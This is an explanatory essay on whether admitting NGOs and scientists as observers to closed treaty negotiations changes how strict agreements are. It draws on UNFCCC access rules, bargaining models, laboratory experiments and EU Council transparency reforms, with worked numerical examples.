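# Observers in Closed Negotiations and the Strength of Technology Safety Agreements

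## What observers are and which meetings they may enter

When governments negotiate agreements on shared dangers, such as greenhouse gases, chemicals, weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence, they let observers attend some of the talks. Observers are people or organisations that are not parties to the negotiations and have no vote. They include campaign groups, trade associations, universities and international agencies. Observers can usually watch the plenary, the full assembly of the parties. But much of the bargaining takes place in informal sessions, outside the plenary and its official record, and the parties often exclude observers from these sessions.

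Supporters of admitting observers argue that observers bring expertise and let the public know what its governments are doing. Opponents argue that delegates compromise more easily unwatched and that an audience encourages posturing, which means taking a harder position than one's own judgement supports. The factual question in this dispute is whether letting non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and independent scientists into informal sessions changes what governments agree, and above all how strict the agreement is. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a good example of how access works because it has written rules on access and, according to its secretariat, more observers than any other UN process.

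### One day of talks

A guide to the climate negotiations by the research institute IIED (2023) includes an imaginary diary of an African negotiator. One entry covers a day near the end of a two-week conference. At ten in the morning the negotiator joins a contact group, a working group that the plenary sets up to negotiate one issue, and by one o'clock the group has finished its text. In the afternoon another contact group meets on an agenda item that is stuck. Informal talks on that item begin at five, resume at seven and run into the night. The conference president calls in some delegates at half past midnight, the informal session reconvenes at two with a new text, and the parties agree at half past four. The closing plenary opens at seven.

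An observer with a conference badge could have watched that plenary, and perhaps the contact groups, if the chairs had left them open and a seat was free. The observer would probably have missed everything after 5 p.m., and would have seen the plenary adopt a text that delegates had agreed on before dawn.

The plenary has interpretation into the six UN languages and is the only setting where the parties formally adopt anything. A contact group usually works in English, under two co-facilitators, one of them from an industrialised country listed by the convention. Allan and Chasek write that a newcomer to such a room finds delegates around a table, a document on a screen, and an argument over whether to write "should" or "shall". Square brackets in the document mark wording that the parties have not agreed.

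Informal consultations can look much the same, with country flags and co-facilitators. Smaller meetings split off from them. A drafting group may work on a single paragraph, and in what diplomats call "informal informals" a few delegates put the flags away and talk without a facilitator. They bring whatever they work out back to the contact group. IIED attributes the number of these meetings mainly to lack of time, since a conference may have around a hundred agenda items and only two weeks. With that schedule, delegates would need small meetings even if nobody wanted secrecy.

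### Who the observers are

UN bodies, other intergovernmental organisations and NGOs can all hold observer status. "NGO" is a broad term here, and the UNFCCC secretariat's background note for its 2022 review of observer participation listed nine NGO constituencies, the loose groupings through which the secretariat deals with some three thousand organisations. Environmental groups form the largest constituency, followed by research and independent organisations, then business and industry. The other six represent farmers, indigenous peoples, local governments, trade unions, women and young people.

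Observer groups all hold the same status but want different things from it. UNFCCC's *Report on the in-session workshop* (2011) summarises a workshop held in Bonn that year. The environmental groups' representative wanted contact groups to be open as a rule and called the existing guidelines vague, while the business representative wanted to keep those guidelines. The research organisations' representative stressed the value of natural and social scientists who can interpret evidence and assess the likely effects of policy choices, and asked for more frequent reports from closed negotiations.

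The same rules admit campaign groups and trade associations whose members the agreement would regulate. The two may push the text in opposite directions, which matters for any claim about strictness. Independent scientists also fit awkwardly, because the convention's procedures recognise organisations and not individuals. A researcher has to make a submission in a university's name even where the university endorses no view, and two colleagues could submit opposite opinions in its name.

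### Degrees of access

The most basic access an observer can have is to the documents. In 2011 the trade unions' representative asked to receive the latest negotiating drafts at the same time as the parties, which suggests that observers were getting them late or not at all. Without the current draft, an observer will find it hard to advise a delegation or even follow an argument about bracketed text.

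Observers who may sit and listen but do nothing else have passive access, and even this can be limited. In 2016, when parties were working out how to carry out the Paris Agreement, ECO, a newsletter of the NGO coalition Climate Action Network, complained that each constituency could send only two people into an informal session. With nine constituencies, that makes at most eighteen seats.

Speaking is the most basic form of active access. NGO constituencies give statements in plenary, but they speak after the parties, which the UNFCCC secretariat has conceded often means addressing an empty room in the middle of the night. The secretariat counted 58 such statements at the 2021 conference in Glasgow. In contact groups and informal sessions, co-facilitators may let observers speak at the end if the parties agree and time permits.

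Observer organisations can answer official calls for submissions, and the secretariat posts their papers online, but in practice they need a delegation to propose any text they want in the draft. Some parties said at the 2011 workshop that material from observers had helped them with their own interventions, which then affected the negotiations. The indigenous peoples' representative asked for a more direct role, with the right to take the floor, join fully in discussions and propose agenda items.

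The last degree is delegation membership, in which a government puts an NGO representative or a scientist on its own team. That person carries a party's badge and can enter sessions closed to observers. This is routine at the International Labour Organization, where national delegations include representatives of workers and employers. In climate negotiations, a delegation member represents the government and may have to keep quiet about what happened inside. A scientist on a delegation may therefore be unable to discuss a draft they have read, while a campaigner in the corridor can criticise it.

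### The climate convention's rules

The basic rule on contact groups is decision 18/CP.4, which the parties adopted in Buenos Aires on 2 November 1998. The convention's implementation body had asked that June for a draft decision on NGOs. The secretariat added intergovernmental organisations because it thought the two matters were closely related, according to UNFCCC's *Participation in contact groups* (1998).

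Under the UNFCCC decision, the presiding officer of a convention body may invite observers to any open-ended contact group unless at least one third of the parties present at that body's session object. The chair of the contact group may close it to observers at any time, and the text does not require the chair to give a reason. Observers therefore attend at the discretion of the presiding officer and the chair, not by right. The one-third threshold gives them some protection against a small group of hostile states when they are invited, but they have no protection if the chair later decides to exclude them.

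The decision does not cover informal consultations. At the 2011 workshop, the United States proposed opening the first informal meeting, wherever practicable, on significant issues that had no contact group. The implementation body included a version of this proposal in its conclusions at the same session. The UNFCCC text recommends that, where an agenda item has no contact group, at least the first and last informal meetings "may be open" to observers, but it also recognises the parties' right to keep them closed. IIED describes attendance at the first and last meetings as normal practice for contact groups, but the official recommendation applies only to informal consultations.

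The recommendation is weak. It would not have helped an observer in the imaginary diary, because the disputed item had a contact group and the guidance did not cover the night session. Where it does apply, observers may hear the opening positions and the result but miss the bargaining in between. In 2021 the implementation body encouraged parties to continue keeping meetings open, "as appropriate".

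### Why meetings close, and why that complicates the evidence

The rules were disputed at the Bonn climate talks in October 2015, two months before the Paris Agreement. According to Eco-Business' *Row over transparency as climate talks told to ‘get serious’* (2015), Japan asked that NGOs stay out of the break-out talks so that negotiations could go more smoothly. The co-chairs then cited the rules on informal meetings and allowed only governments into the "spin-off" groups, which soon numbered nine. Observers have made similar complaints at the UN talks on a plastics treaty.

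Some 135 developing countries had wanted the observers admitted. In ECO's *#KeepUsInTheRoom*, campaigners compared that number with a possible 195 parties and disputed the co-chairs' claim that the parties had agreed to this procedure at an earlier meeting in Doha. If all 195 had been present and the contact-group rule had applied, an objection would have needed 65 parties, and only 60 were left. The chairs could still have closed the groups on their own authority. But the 135 countries' support could defeat an objection only if the meetings were legally "contact groups", and these were labelled "informal".

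Nasiritousi and Linnér (2016), in *Open or closed meetings*, used interviews and UNFCCC documents to show that the sensitivity of a subject, the usual explanation for closing meetings, is insufficient. Sensitivity matters, but it doesn't explain which issues count as sensitive or how the decision to close a meeting is made. They considered three perspectives: functional efficiency (roughly, whether closing a meeting helps the parties get their work done), political dynamics, and historical institutionalism, the study of how inherited rules and habits shape later choices. Each explained some aspects of the negotiations better than others, and they concluded that the institutional factors and the politics of observers' involvement deserved closer study.

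All three were present to some degree in Bonn. Japan gave an efficiency reason, the parties split over who would gain from having NGOs present, and the co-chairs relied on an existing rule. Eco-Business quoted observers who said that closing the groups had not sped up the talks, but they said so after only about a day, which is too soon to tell. The Paris Agreement does not settle the matter either, because nobody knows what the same delegates would have written with observers watching.

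The number of observers also affects access. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, registered observers rose from 10,270 at Glasgow in 2021 to more than 17,500 two years later. Worley (2021) reported for the news site Devex that activists at Glasgow spoke of a "quasi ban" on watching negotiations. The secretariat later attributed observers' difficulties there partly to technical problems and partly to the size of the crowd. Some restrictions apply outside the meeting rooms. Euronews (2026) reported that Climate Action Network received only five press conference slots at the June 2026 talks in Bonn, after three decades of daily briefings.

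All this creates a selection problem in measuring what observers do. Chairs and parties choose which meetings to close, and their reasons may also explain the outcome. Suppose a researcher compares fifty open sessions with fifty closed ones and finds weaker texts from the closed sessions. The observers' absence may have weakened the texts, or the parties may have closed the sessions where they disagreed most, which would have produced weak texts even with observers present. The bias can also run the other way if chairs close meetings once a deal is near, because the closed sessions then look productive.

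Comparing open and closed sessions on equally sensitive issues is not enough, because Nasiritousi and Linnér found that sessions also close for reasons other than sensitivity. Better evidence might come from sessions that closed because the room was too small or because an old rule classified them as informal. Those reasons may have little to do with the issue under negotiation, so these sessions allow a fairer comparison than sessions that one side fought to close.

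### Four outcomes

A fair comparison also needs a definite outcome, and studies of observers often conflate four. Reaching agreement means the parties adopt a text. Stringency, which political scientists also call depth, is how much the text requires of the parties beyond what they would have done anyway. For example, if a country already heading for a 15% cut in emissions promises a 20% cut, the promise has a depth of five percentage points. Ratification is the step, usually domestic, by which a state accepts the agreement as binding. Compliance is doing what the agreement requires.

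Observers can affect more than one of these, in different ways. In *Can Non-State Actors Help to Overcome* (2019), a paper on international cooperation, non-state actors take part in negotiations and also shape how people at home see an agreement's costs and benefits. The same organisation might strengthen a clause during drafting and later campaign against ratification because the clause was still too weak.

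A stricter agreement can cut emissions by more or less than a weaker one, depending on how many states ratify and comply. In a hypothetical case, ten states each emit 100 units of a pollutant, and none would cut anything without a treaty. In a closed room they agree on a 20% cut, all ten ratify and comply, and emissions fall by 200 units. With observers present, a scientist shows that 40% is feasible, delegates find it awkward to argue for less, and they agree on 40%. But some governments cannot get their parliaments to approve it. If six states ratify and comply, emissions fall by 240 units, so observer access has helped. If only four do, emissions fall by just 160. A researcher who looked only at the text would count both cases as successes because the target doubled, even though fewer states ratified.

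Observers could also affect compliance separately from the strictness of the text, because those who heard what the delegates meant by a clause are well placed to notice when a government later reads it differently. If the demand for 40% had broken up the talks, there would be no text to score, and the case would be missing from any collection of finished treaties. A researcher who studied only that collection could find that openness goes with stricter agreements, partly because openness had prevented some weaker ones from being concluded.

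## What bargaining theory predicts when negotiators are watched

Whether an audience leads to a stricter agreement or to no agreement depends on what the audience knows and what it can do to a negotiator who disappoints it. Economists and political scientists have studied this with mathematical models that compare open-door bargaining, in which outsiders see the offers as negotiators make them, with closed-door bargaining, in which outsiders see only the result. The outsiders in these models are usually the people the negotiator represents, such as voters or a client, and not NGOs or scientists.

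### When the public doubts a negotiator's loyalty

*Open-door or closed-door* (Stasavage, 2004) presents a model that applies to both international and domestic talks. In the model, the public does not know whether its negotiator shares its interests or has some other aim, such as protecting a favoured industry. It also knows less than the negotiator about what the other side will accept, so it cannot easily tell whether a concession was necessary. The negotiator cares about the agreement and about looking loyal.

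A hypothetical example shows why this leads to posturing. Suppose two of eight negotiators are disloyal and always concede. The other six are loyal and concede only when a compromise is the best result available, which is half the time. Five negotiators then concede, two of them disloyal. A member of the public who sees a negotiator concede should raise the estimated chance that the negotiator is disloyal from 25% to 40%, and one who sees a negotiator hold firm should lower it to zero. A loyal negotiator who knows that a compromise is best therefore loses reputation by conceding, and may hold out instead.

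The pressure to hold firm grows as more negotiators do so. If all six loyal negotiators hold firm, only disloyal ones concede, so observers can be sure that anyone who concedes is disloyal. The disloyal negotiators then have a reason to hold firm too. Once they do, observers can't judge loyalty by who holds firm, and more talks fail.

When negotiations are closed, the public sees the final text but not who gave way or when. This lets a loyal negotiator compromise without looking like a traitor, but it also lets a disloyal one give away the public's interests and blame the other side. In the model, the main benefit of openness is that it makes such disloyalty harder.

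Stasavage derived four hypotheses about the relative benefits of open and closed negotiations and which actors will prefer each. Their general pattern follows from the trade-off between posturing and discipline. The public benefits more from openness when it has good reason to distrust its negotiator, and more from secrecy when the negotiator is probably loyal and better informed than the public. Negotiators' own preferences are harder to interpret, because a disloyal negotiator wants closed doors to hide a bad deal, but a loyal one may want them to make a good deal. A request for a closed session, like Japan's at Bonn in 2015, is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

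To support the hypotheses, Stasavage used eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and a more recent dispute over publicity in the European Union's Council of Ministers.

### Doubts about skill, and the power to end the talks

An audience may trust a negotiator's motives and still doubt their ability. Fingleton and Raith (2005) modelled a sale in which one agent bargains for the seller and another for the buyer. Agents differ in how well they can discover the other side's reservation price, the worst price that side would accept. The seller and the buyer do not know each other's reservation price or how skilled their own agents are, and the agents want to look skilled to help their careers.

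In equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing strategy alone, skilled agents make the best use of what they know. Unskilled agents switch at random between aggressive and soft bids to try to pass as skilled. Suppose the most a buyer will pay is either 60 or 100. A skilled agent for the seller finds out which and asks for that amount. An unskilled agent who always asked for 60 would never lose a sale, but the client would eventually notice that the agent never got 100.

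Fingleton and Raith compared open-door and closed-door bargaining in an earlier working paper, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*. In their model, low-skill agents bargain more aggressively when their clients can watch the whole process, because each bid is a chance to influence the client's opinion. This posturing makes delay and disagreement more likely, so closed-door bargaining is more efficient.

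What an observer could contribute depends on whether the negotiator's loyalty or skill is in doubt. Fingleton and Raith's unskilled agent does not know how far the other side can go, and an expert in the room could explain it. The loyal negotiator in Stasavage's model already knows that the compromise is best but rejects it for fear of the audience, so expert advice would change nothing unless the audience heard it too.

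In Perry and Samuelson's (1994) *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, the audience has more direct power. One of the two negotiators represents a constituency that must approve any final agreement. When the doors are open, the constituents can also end the talks after seeing an offer rejected. What Perry and Samuelson call the learning effect raises the other side's payoff from rejecting an offer, while the termination effect lowers it, since the constituents may end the talks.

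In Perry and Samuelson's model, the termination effect always outweighs the learning effect, so opening the talks makes the other side less likely to reject offers and lets the constituency's negotiator demand more. For example, suppose the other side has an offer worth 5 and expects to get 6 if it refuses and keeps talking. In closed talks, it refuses. In open talks, the learning effect might raise the later deal to 7, but if there is a 40% chance that the constituents end the talks and leave it with nothing, refusing is worth only 4.2 on average, so it accepts the 5.

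Here, negotiators who take a hard line while observed are responding sensibly to a stronger position rather than posturing. But this result depends on the audience being able to stop the talks. Legislators who must ratify a treaty might come close to having that power, but an NGO observing a conference does not, unless the other side believes the NGO can turn the legislators against the deal.

### The information argument

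These models give the audience no expertise of its own. Raustiala (1997), in *States, NGOs, and International Environmental Institutions*, started from what NGOs know and can do. He argued that NGO participation improves states' ability to regulate globally without undermining their sovereignty, and he tested this against the restructuring of the World Bank's environment facility. On this view, governments let NGOs in because governments benefit. Raustiala later described NGOs as important in treaty-making but largely under the control of states, in *The Role of NGOs in International Treaty-Making* (2011).

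*A closer look at the information provision rationale* (Böhmelt, 2012) distinguishes observers' knowledge of what voters want from their policy and scientific expertise. Vanuatu, for example, has tended to appoint NGO representatives skilled in environmental law to its climate delegation. Observers might also know something about another government's position, such as what a proposed cut would cost its industries, which can show where a compromise is possible.

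Political scientists often represent such a compromise with a spatial model, which places the possible agreements along a line. Suppose two countries are negotiating a cut in emissions, and without an agreement the cut will be zero. Country A's ideal cut is 20% and Country B's is 30%. Each will accept any figure closer to its ideal than zero is, so A will accept up to 40%. But B wrongly believes that A's ideal is 10%, so it expects A to refuse anything above 20%. If B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it will propose 20%. If an observer can show B what A would really accept, B will propose 30% instead, and A will agree.

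A was better off without the observer, because it was getting exactly the 20% it wanted, so it would have had a reason to keep the observer out of the room. Bargaining theorists have long treated private information about the least each side can accept as a cause of damaging disputes, since each side gains by overstating that minimum.

Better information can also lead a negotiator to propose a weaker text. If A's true ideal is 12%, it will refuse anything above 24%. A badly informed B might propose 30% and get no agreement. If an observer informs B of A's limit, B proposes 24% and A accepts. The proposal is less strict, but the result is stricter than having no agreement. A general claim that expertise pushes agreements towards higher standards leaves out cases like this.

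Böhmelt and Betzold (2013), in *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations*, argued that wider access and more active environmental groups can help states reach stronger commitments. They found a statistical association in data on environmental agreements but did not claim that access caused the commitments. They accepted that NGO information may sometimes be partial, but quoted Raustiala's reply that a "plurality of sources provides a check on exaggeration". That reply is more convincing when the groups in the room have different interests than when they all belong to one coalition.

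Böhmelt tested part of the information argument on the make-up of national delegations at the climate talks from 1995 to 2004. Since nobody can measure the flow of information directly, he looked at which governments should need outside experts most. These were governments with weak bureaucracies, governments for which climate change is especially important, and democracies, whose leaders have more to lose from a failed policy. If information explained why delegations included civil society groups, these governments should have included more of them. The results indicated that this explanation was unlikely to hold for these delegations, and he turned to alternatives.

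This is a problem for the claim that governments admit outsiders mainly for their knowledge. It is less of a problem for the claim that outsiders improve agreements, because a government might put a campaigner on its team to please voters and still learn something useful. Outsiders can also take part in the talks without joining a delegation, and governments may get expertise from observers in other ways.

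### A worked example

The two lines of argument can be compared in a hypothetical case. A negotiator has three options. A weak deal is worth 3 to the public and brings the negotiator a private gain of 4, perhaps the gratitude of an industry that would escape regulation. A sound compromise is worth 6 to the public. A hard demand is worth 10 to the public if the other side accepts it, which happens with probability 0.45. If the other side refuses, there is no agreement and nobody gets anything. The negotiator values each outcome at the sum of the public's benefit and the private gain.

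An uninformed audience cannot tell the weak deal from the compromise, so the negotiator loses 3 in reputation for any outcome short of the hard demand. If an informed observer is watching, the negotiator loses 3 only for the weak deal, because the observer can tell the two apart.

| Option | Average value to the public | Negotiator's payoff, unwatched | Negotiator's payoff, uninformed audience | Negotiator's payoff, informed observer |
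|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak deal | 3 | **7** | 4 | 4 |
| Sound compromise | 6 | 6 | 3 | **6** |
| Hard demand | 4.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 4.5 |

The figures in bold mark the negotiator's choice. An unwatched negotiator takes the weak deal. With an uninformed audience, the negotiator makes the hard demand, which carries a 55% risk of failure. With an informed observer, the negotiator chooses the compromise, which is the best of the three for the public.

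Even the uninformed audience helps in this case, raising the public's average benefit from 3 to 4.5, because the negotiator is disloyal. A loyal negotiator, who has no private gain to collect, would choose the compromise when unwatched, giving the public an average benefit of 6. In front of the uninformed audience, that negotiator gets 3 for the compromise and 4.5 for the hard demand, so they choose the hard demand and the public's average benefit falls to 4.5. If the public cannot tell which kind of negotiator it has, letting an uninformed audience watch raises its expected benefit only when the chance of disloyalty is above one half.

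The size of the charge also matters. Suppose the uninformed audience charges only 2. The disloyal negotiator now gets 5 from the weak deal and sticks with it. The loyal negotiator gets only 4 from the compromise and switches to the hard demand. This is worse for the public than closed negotiations, because the pressure spoils good compromises without stopping bad deals. An informed observer needs much less leverage, since any charge above 1 will turn the disloyal negotiator towards the compromise.

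An observer's advice can help even when the observer cannot punish anyone. Suppose a loyal negotiator overestimates the hard demand's chance of success at 70%. The demand then appears to be worth 7, more than the compromise. A scientist who understands the other side's costs could correct the estimate to 45%, and the negotiator would choose the compromise without any threat to their reputation.

### How real observers differ from the audience in the models

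The informed observer in the table is idealized. It can recognize a sound compromise, wants the public to benefit and can punish a negotiator for a bad deal. Real observers may lack one or more of these qualities.

Some observers, including many trade associations, want weaker rules. Durkee, in the *Yale Law Journal*, gave the example of the World Coal Association, whose main purpose is to lobby for corporate clients. A well-informed lobbyist might penalize the negotiator for agreeing to anything stricter than the weak deal. In the worked example, a penalty above 3 would lead even a loyal negotiator to choose the weak deal over the compromise.

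Excluding business would also have a drawback, because regulated companies often hold the technical knowledge that delegates need. In *The Business of Treaties* (2016), Durkee noted that business expertise can seem indispensable to the treaties that keep cargo ships and aircraft moving. But the best-informed observer in the room may also have the most to gain from a weak text. Delegates can check that observer's evidence against what other observers tell them, as Raustiala suggested, but only if the others know enough to challenge it.

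Observers have less leverage when they must keep the talks confidential. They can still advise a delegate or show doubt or disapproval, but they cannot easily damage the delegate's reputation at home. If a promise of silence cut the charge in the worked example from 3 to 0.5, the disloyal negotiator would go back to the weak deal, but the scientist's correction to a mistaken estimate would still be valuable.

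An observer who is free to report can create a different problem by exposing delegates to an uninformed audience. A campaign group may understand why a delegate accepted 30% instead of 40%, but still post that the delegate "blocked" the higher figure. The delegate may then start posturing for the people who read the post. Admitting experts to a closed room therefore brings the benefits of an informed audience only if they report what they understood as well as what they saw.

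Observers may also have too little influence to matter. Böhmelt quoted a 1999 article in which Björkbom judged that NGO pressure in the negotiating room had only a marginal effect on the results of European talks about cross-border air pollution. Björkbom thought this was partly because NGOs could act only as observers.

The number of parties also matters. Fingleton and Raith's model and Perry and Samuelson's model each have two bargainers, while a UN conference can have nearly two hundred. When every party must agree, one delegate who postures can hold up the whole text. If each of twenty delegations has an independent 5% chance of holding it up, the chance that none does is about 36%. A small effect of publicity on each negotiator could therefore have a large effect on the talks.

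### Which predictions can be tested

Experimenters can test for posturing by having people bargain over money, showing some audiences every offer and others only the result, and counting how often talks break down. They set the payoffs, so they know which offer a negotiator should have made, whereas researchers who study real talks can rarely tell whether a delegate's hard line was sincere.

Stasavage's model and Perry and Samuelson's both predict harder demands when negotiators are watched, so harder demands alone would not show which model is right. If negotiators are posturing, as in Stasavage's model, more talks should break down. If the audience can end the talks, as in Perry and Samuelson's, the other side should be less willing to reject any given offer. Researchers therefore need a record of rejections and breakdowns as well as opening positions, and few negotiations leave one.

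Fingleton and Raith's model implies that the least skilled negotiators change their behaviour most when watched. A researcher could test this by comparing newcomers with veterans before and after a committee opens its meetings, although years of service are a rough measure of skill.

Under the information argument, observers should have the most influence on technical clauses and among delegations with few experts of their own. If observers matter because of what they tell delegates, a promise of confidentiality should make little difference to the text. But most of their effect should disappear under such a promise if they matter because delegates fear exposure. Another way to separate advice from pressure would be to compare scientists on delegations with scientists attending as observers, but governments choose their own delegates, so selection could again bias the comparison.

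Testing whether an audience leaves the public better off on average is much harder, because failed talks leave no text to score. A researcher who scored only finished texts would find that the uninformed audience in the worked example did better than the informed observer, with agreements worth 10 instead of 6. The researcher would also have to find the talks that failed and estimate what each might have produced.

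## Experiments, and bodies that changed how open they were

Since the 1960s, social psychologists have run bargaining experiments that test whether people compromise less when someone is watching. Political scientists and economists have studied institutions that became more open, such as the EU's Council of Ministers and the US Federal Reserve. The audience in this research is usually a negotiator's own side or the general public, not an NGO or a scientist. Most studies also measure how people bargain rather than how strict a text they write.

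### Bargaining in front of one's own side

A typical experiment lasts two hours at most. Each participant, usually a student, receives a briefing, prepares a position and bargains with someone from another team. The experimenter randomly assigns some participants to bargain in front of teammates or other onlookers and the rest to bargain in private, which removes the selection problem. The experimenter then measures how far each person moves from their opening position.

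In an early experiment of this kind, *Looking Tough* (1979), Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton found that negotiators bargained more aggressively when their constituents could watch them, and reached deals worth less to the two sides combined. Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues report in *From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Carnevale's work, that watched negotiators in this line of research made more threats, argued more and tried harder to raise their own status. Men turned to such tactics when watched, while women were more contentious than men when there was no audience.

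Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, pooled more than 70 bargaining experiments published over 25 years to compare the size of this effect with others. Five of them tested visibility, with samples ranging from a few dozen observations to a little under 200. The correlation between being watched and refusing to compromise averaged 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all negotiators were watched and half of the whole group held firm, this correlation would mean that 64% of the watched negotiators held firm, against 36% of the others.

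Other features of the situation mattered more than visibility. Negotiators who had prepared a strategy, instead of just studying the issues, were less willing to compromise, with an average correlation of 0.39. A competitive attitude to the talks had an effect of the same size. In the journal version of the analysis (Druckman, 1994), visibility was among the weakest of nine influences.

The five experiments also suggest that audiences matter most when people fear embarrassment. The effect was largest (0.39) in the experiment where participants had to describe embarrassing feelings in front of an audience and lost money if they departed from their instructions. It was smallest (0.18) in the one where participants defended a position they did not hold and had little at stake.

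In the experiments, the teammate watching a student bargain is on the student's side and may be judging the student's performance, much like a minister sitting behind a diplomat. An NGO is neither the diplomat's employer nor a constituent, and can hurt the diplomat only indirectly, for instance through the press or parliament. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the pressure an NGO can apply. But they may also understate the effects of publicity, because the student is finished after two hours, while a diplomat has a career and years of further talks to think about. Druckman similarly suggested that visibility had fewer consequences in the laboratory than in international negotiations.

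Druckman also compared the pooled results with a simulated conference on an international commission to regulate industrial emissions. One group of participants were scientists who knew the subject, and another were diplomats experienced in international negotiation. Conditions designed to encourage compromise had almost twice the effect of the average single factor in the earlier experiments, 0.59 against 0.31. But Druckman changed many conditions at once, so the gap can't be credited to publicity. In the final stage, for example, some delegates had light media coverage, a deadline and a mediator's proposal, while others had heavy coverage, no deadline and no proposal. Participants did rate media coverage as an important influence on their decisions late in the talks, but this is weaker evidence because people may misjudge what influenced them.

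Even if audiences reliably discourage compromise, they could make a treaty either stricter or weaker. The experiments measured movement from an opening position, but a treaty's strictness also depends on which side moves. Suppose one government wants a 40% cut in emissions and another wants 10%. If both have supporters in the room and hold firm, there may be no agreement. If only the first does, the result may be closer to 40%.

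### What the public thinks of talks without civil society

Two survey experiments measured the public's reaction rather than the negotiators'. In *Effects of Civil Society Involvement on Popular Legitimacy of Global Environmental Governance* (2013), Bernauer and Gampfer varied what respondents read about the role of civil society groups in climate negotiations, and found that support for the negotiations was lower when the groups were left out. Bernauer and colleagues found the same effect in China in *Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-making?* (2016). The Chinese state gives NGOs much less freedom than democracies do, so the preference does not seem to depend on living in a democracy.

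The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read different descriptions, so they could attribute the difference in support to the description. But they measured approval of the process. Respondents did not compare a treaty that observers had helped draft with one written without them, so the experiments cannot show that observers make treaties stricter.

Public approval could indirectly affect how strict agreements are. A government that expects its voters to trust an agreement may feel able to sign a more demanding one, and its parliament may be more willing to ratify it. Neither experiment tested whether governments behave this way. A more cynical government could instead win approval by admitting NGOs to the plenary while keeping them out of the rooms where delegates settle the text, since few members of the public know which sessions are open.

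### Published records in the EU Council

National ministers pass EU laws in the Council of Ministers, usually together with the European Parliament. The Council worked almost entirely in secret until the late 1990s. Its decision records went online in 1999, and a 2001 regulation gave the public wider access to documents. Since December 2009, the Lisbon Treaty has required ministers to debate and vote on draft laws in public.

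In *Transparency vs efficiency?*, Hagemann and Franchino (2016) disputed the common view that such reforms make agreement harder. They modelled a negotiation in which one government, whose support is essential, can demand an amendment to a draft law. If the others refuse, a strong government will vote the law down, while a weak one will support it anyway. The others can't tell which kind they are facing, and a weak government may pretend to be strong.

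This example uses hypothetical figures to illustrate Hagemann and Franchino's reasoning. Suppose the original law is worth 10 to the other governments, the amended law 6 and no law 0. They should accept the amendment if they think its proposer is more than 40% likely to be strong. Suppose also that three quarters of proposers are weak. To a weak government, the amended law is worth 10 and the original 4. Drafting an amendment lowers its payoff by 1, and posing as strong in public lowers it by a further 2 through lost reputation. A successful bluff therefore leaves it with 7, compared with 4 if it stays quiet.

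If every weak government bluffed, the governments receiving demands would reject them all, and bluffing would stop being worthwhile. In equilibrium, half of the weak governments bluff, and the governments receiving demands reject half of them. Some of the rejected demands come from strong governments, which then vote the law down, and one negotiation in eight fails this way.

Now suppose an official record raises the penalty for posing as strong from 2 to 6. Even a successful bluff would leave a weak government with only 3, so it makes no demand. The other governments know that any demand comes from a strong government, and they accept it. No negotiation fails, and governments propose amendments in 25% of cases instead of 62.5%.

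In Hagemann and Franchino's model, publicity exposes a bluff mainly to the other governments, whose negotiators the bluffer will meet again next month. In Stasavage's model, described earlier, negotiators hold out to impress the public at home, so publicity makes failure more likely. Both effects could occur in the same negotiation. Hagemann and Franchino's model also doesn't show whether publicity makes laws stricter, since the amendments that disappear could have made the law either stronger or weaker.

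The Council's record from 1999 to 2014 gives the model some support. The number of laws passed each year fluctuated, but it didn't fall when the 2001 regulation took effect. It fell most after the EU admitted new members in 2004 and 2007, and after the Lisbon Treaty. The average time from proposal to adoption fell from 24 months in 1999–2004 to 17 months in 2009–2014. Hagemann and Franchino interviewed 23 people, and none of the senior Council and national officials among them blamed the changes in output on public access to records.

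Hagemann and Franchino argued that if transparency seriously obstructed agreement, some sign of it should have appeared, especially with so many new governments negotiating. They did not treat the evidence as a strict test. The Council nearly doubled in size over the same period, and a parallel push to pass laws at first reading probably shortened negotiations. Their argument is reasonable for large effects, but these other changes could easily have hidden a small rise in failures.

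Governments did disagree more openly. The share of laws with a recorded "no" vote or abstention rose from about 16% in the first four years to nearly 35% in the last four. This may help explain why the Council kept working. Novak and Hillebrandt, who studied how the Council justifies refusing access to documents, pointed out that a government can vote against a law in public to show its voters that it defended the national interest and lost. It can then carry out the law without looking as if it had given in.

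That option depends on majority voting, which the Council used for more than 85% of its laws. Several of Hagemann and Franchino's interviewees said that where the rules required unanimity, public records could make agreement harder if the subject was important to a government. Treaty negotiators usually work by consensus, and a safety treaty is likely to involve important national interests. The reassuring result from the Council therefore applies least to negotiations over safety treaties.

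The records were also incomplete. Governments could still withhold documents to protect national interests or the decision-making process, and research that Hagemann and Franchino cited found many details missing from the published files, especially just after the 2004 and 2007 enlargements. This remaining secrecy may help explain how the Council coped with openness.

### Closed lunches

Ministers could also talk outside the formal sessions, at working lunches during Council meetings. Normally only the minister attends from each country, along with the responsible European commissioner and a senior Council official. Nobody takes minutes or circulates papers, and there is no link to the listening rooms where other officials can follow a formal session.

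If transparency rules push negotiation into informal settings, ministers should use these lunches more as their formal meetings open up. In an early draft of *Negotiating with your mouth full*, Kleine counted 2,270 Council meetings and 790 meal breaks between 1990 and 2018. The number of meetings stayed fairly steady, at about 39 every six months, but the share with a meal break rose around 1995, 2000 and 2005.

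In 2013, the EU's agriculture ministers were holding a public session on farm policy reform when the chair stopped for lunch. Afterwards the chair reopened the session and announced that the ministers had reached a compromise. The summary did not indicate which countries had won concessions or given way. Anyone watching the broadcast could have seen the ministers disagree and then seen the result, but not the discussion that led to it. Alexander Stubb, then a Finnish member of the European Parliament, had already complained that "many of the main decisions are now taken over lunches".

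The finished study covered 1990 to 2019. Kleine and Huntington found that informal breaks were associated both with reforms that increased transparency and with Euroscepticism at home, according to LSE's *European Institute academic and alumnus join forces on collaborative research* (2024). The association with Euroscepticism matters because ministers facing Eurosceptic opponents have more to fear from a public concession. If ministers took breaks only to eat, or because their agendas were longer, domestic politics should make little difference.

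Other factors could explain part of the increase. The rise around 1995 came well before the 2001 regulation, as three new countries joined. Later enlargements made the formal meetings much more crowded, which would have given ministers a reason to prefer smaller meetings even without cameras. Kleine treated crowding as another form of openness, since more people in the room made secrets harder to keep. Separating crowding from publicity would help in deciding whether to admit observers, because a few silent observers add publicity without adding many people.

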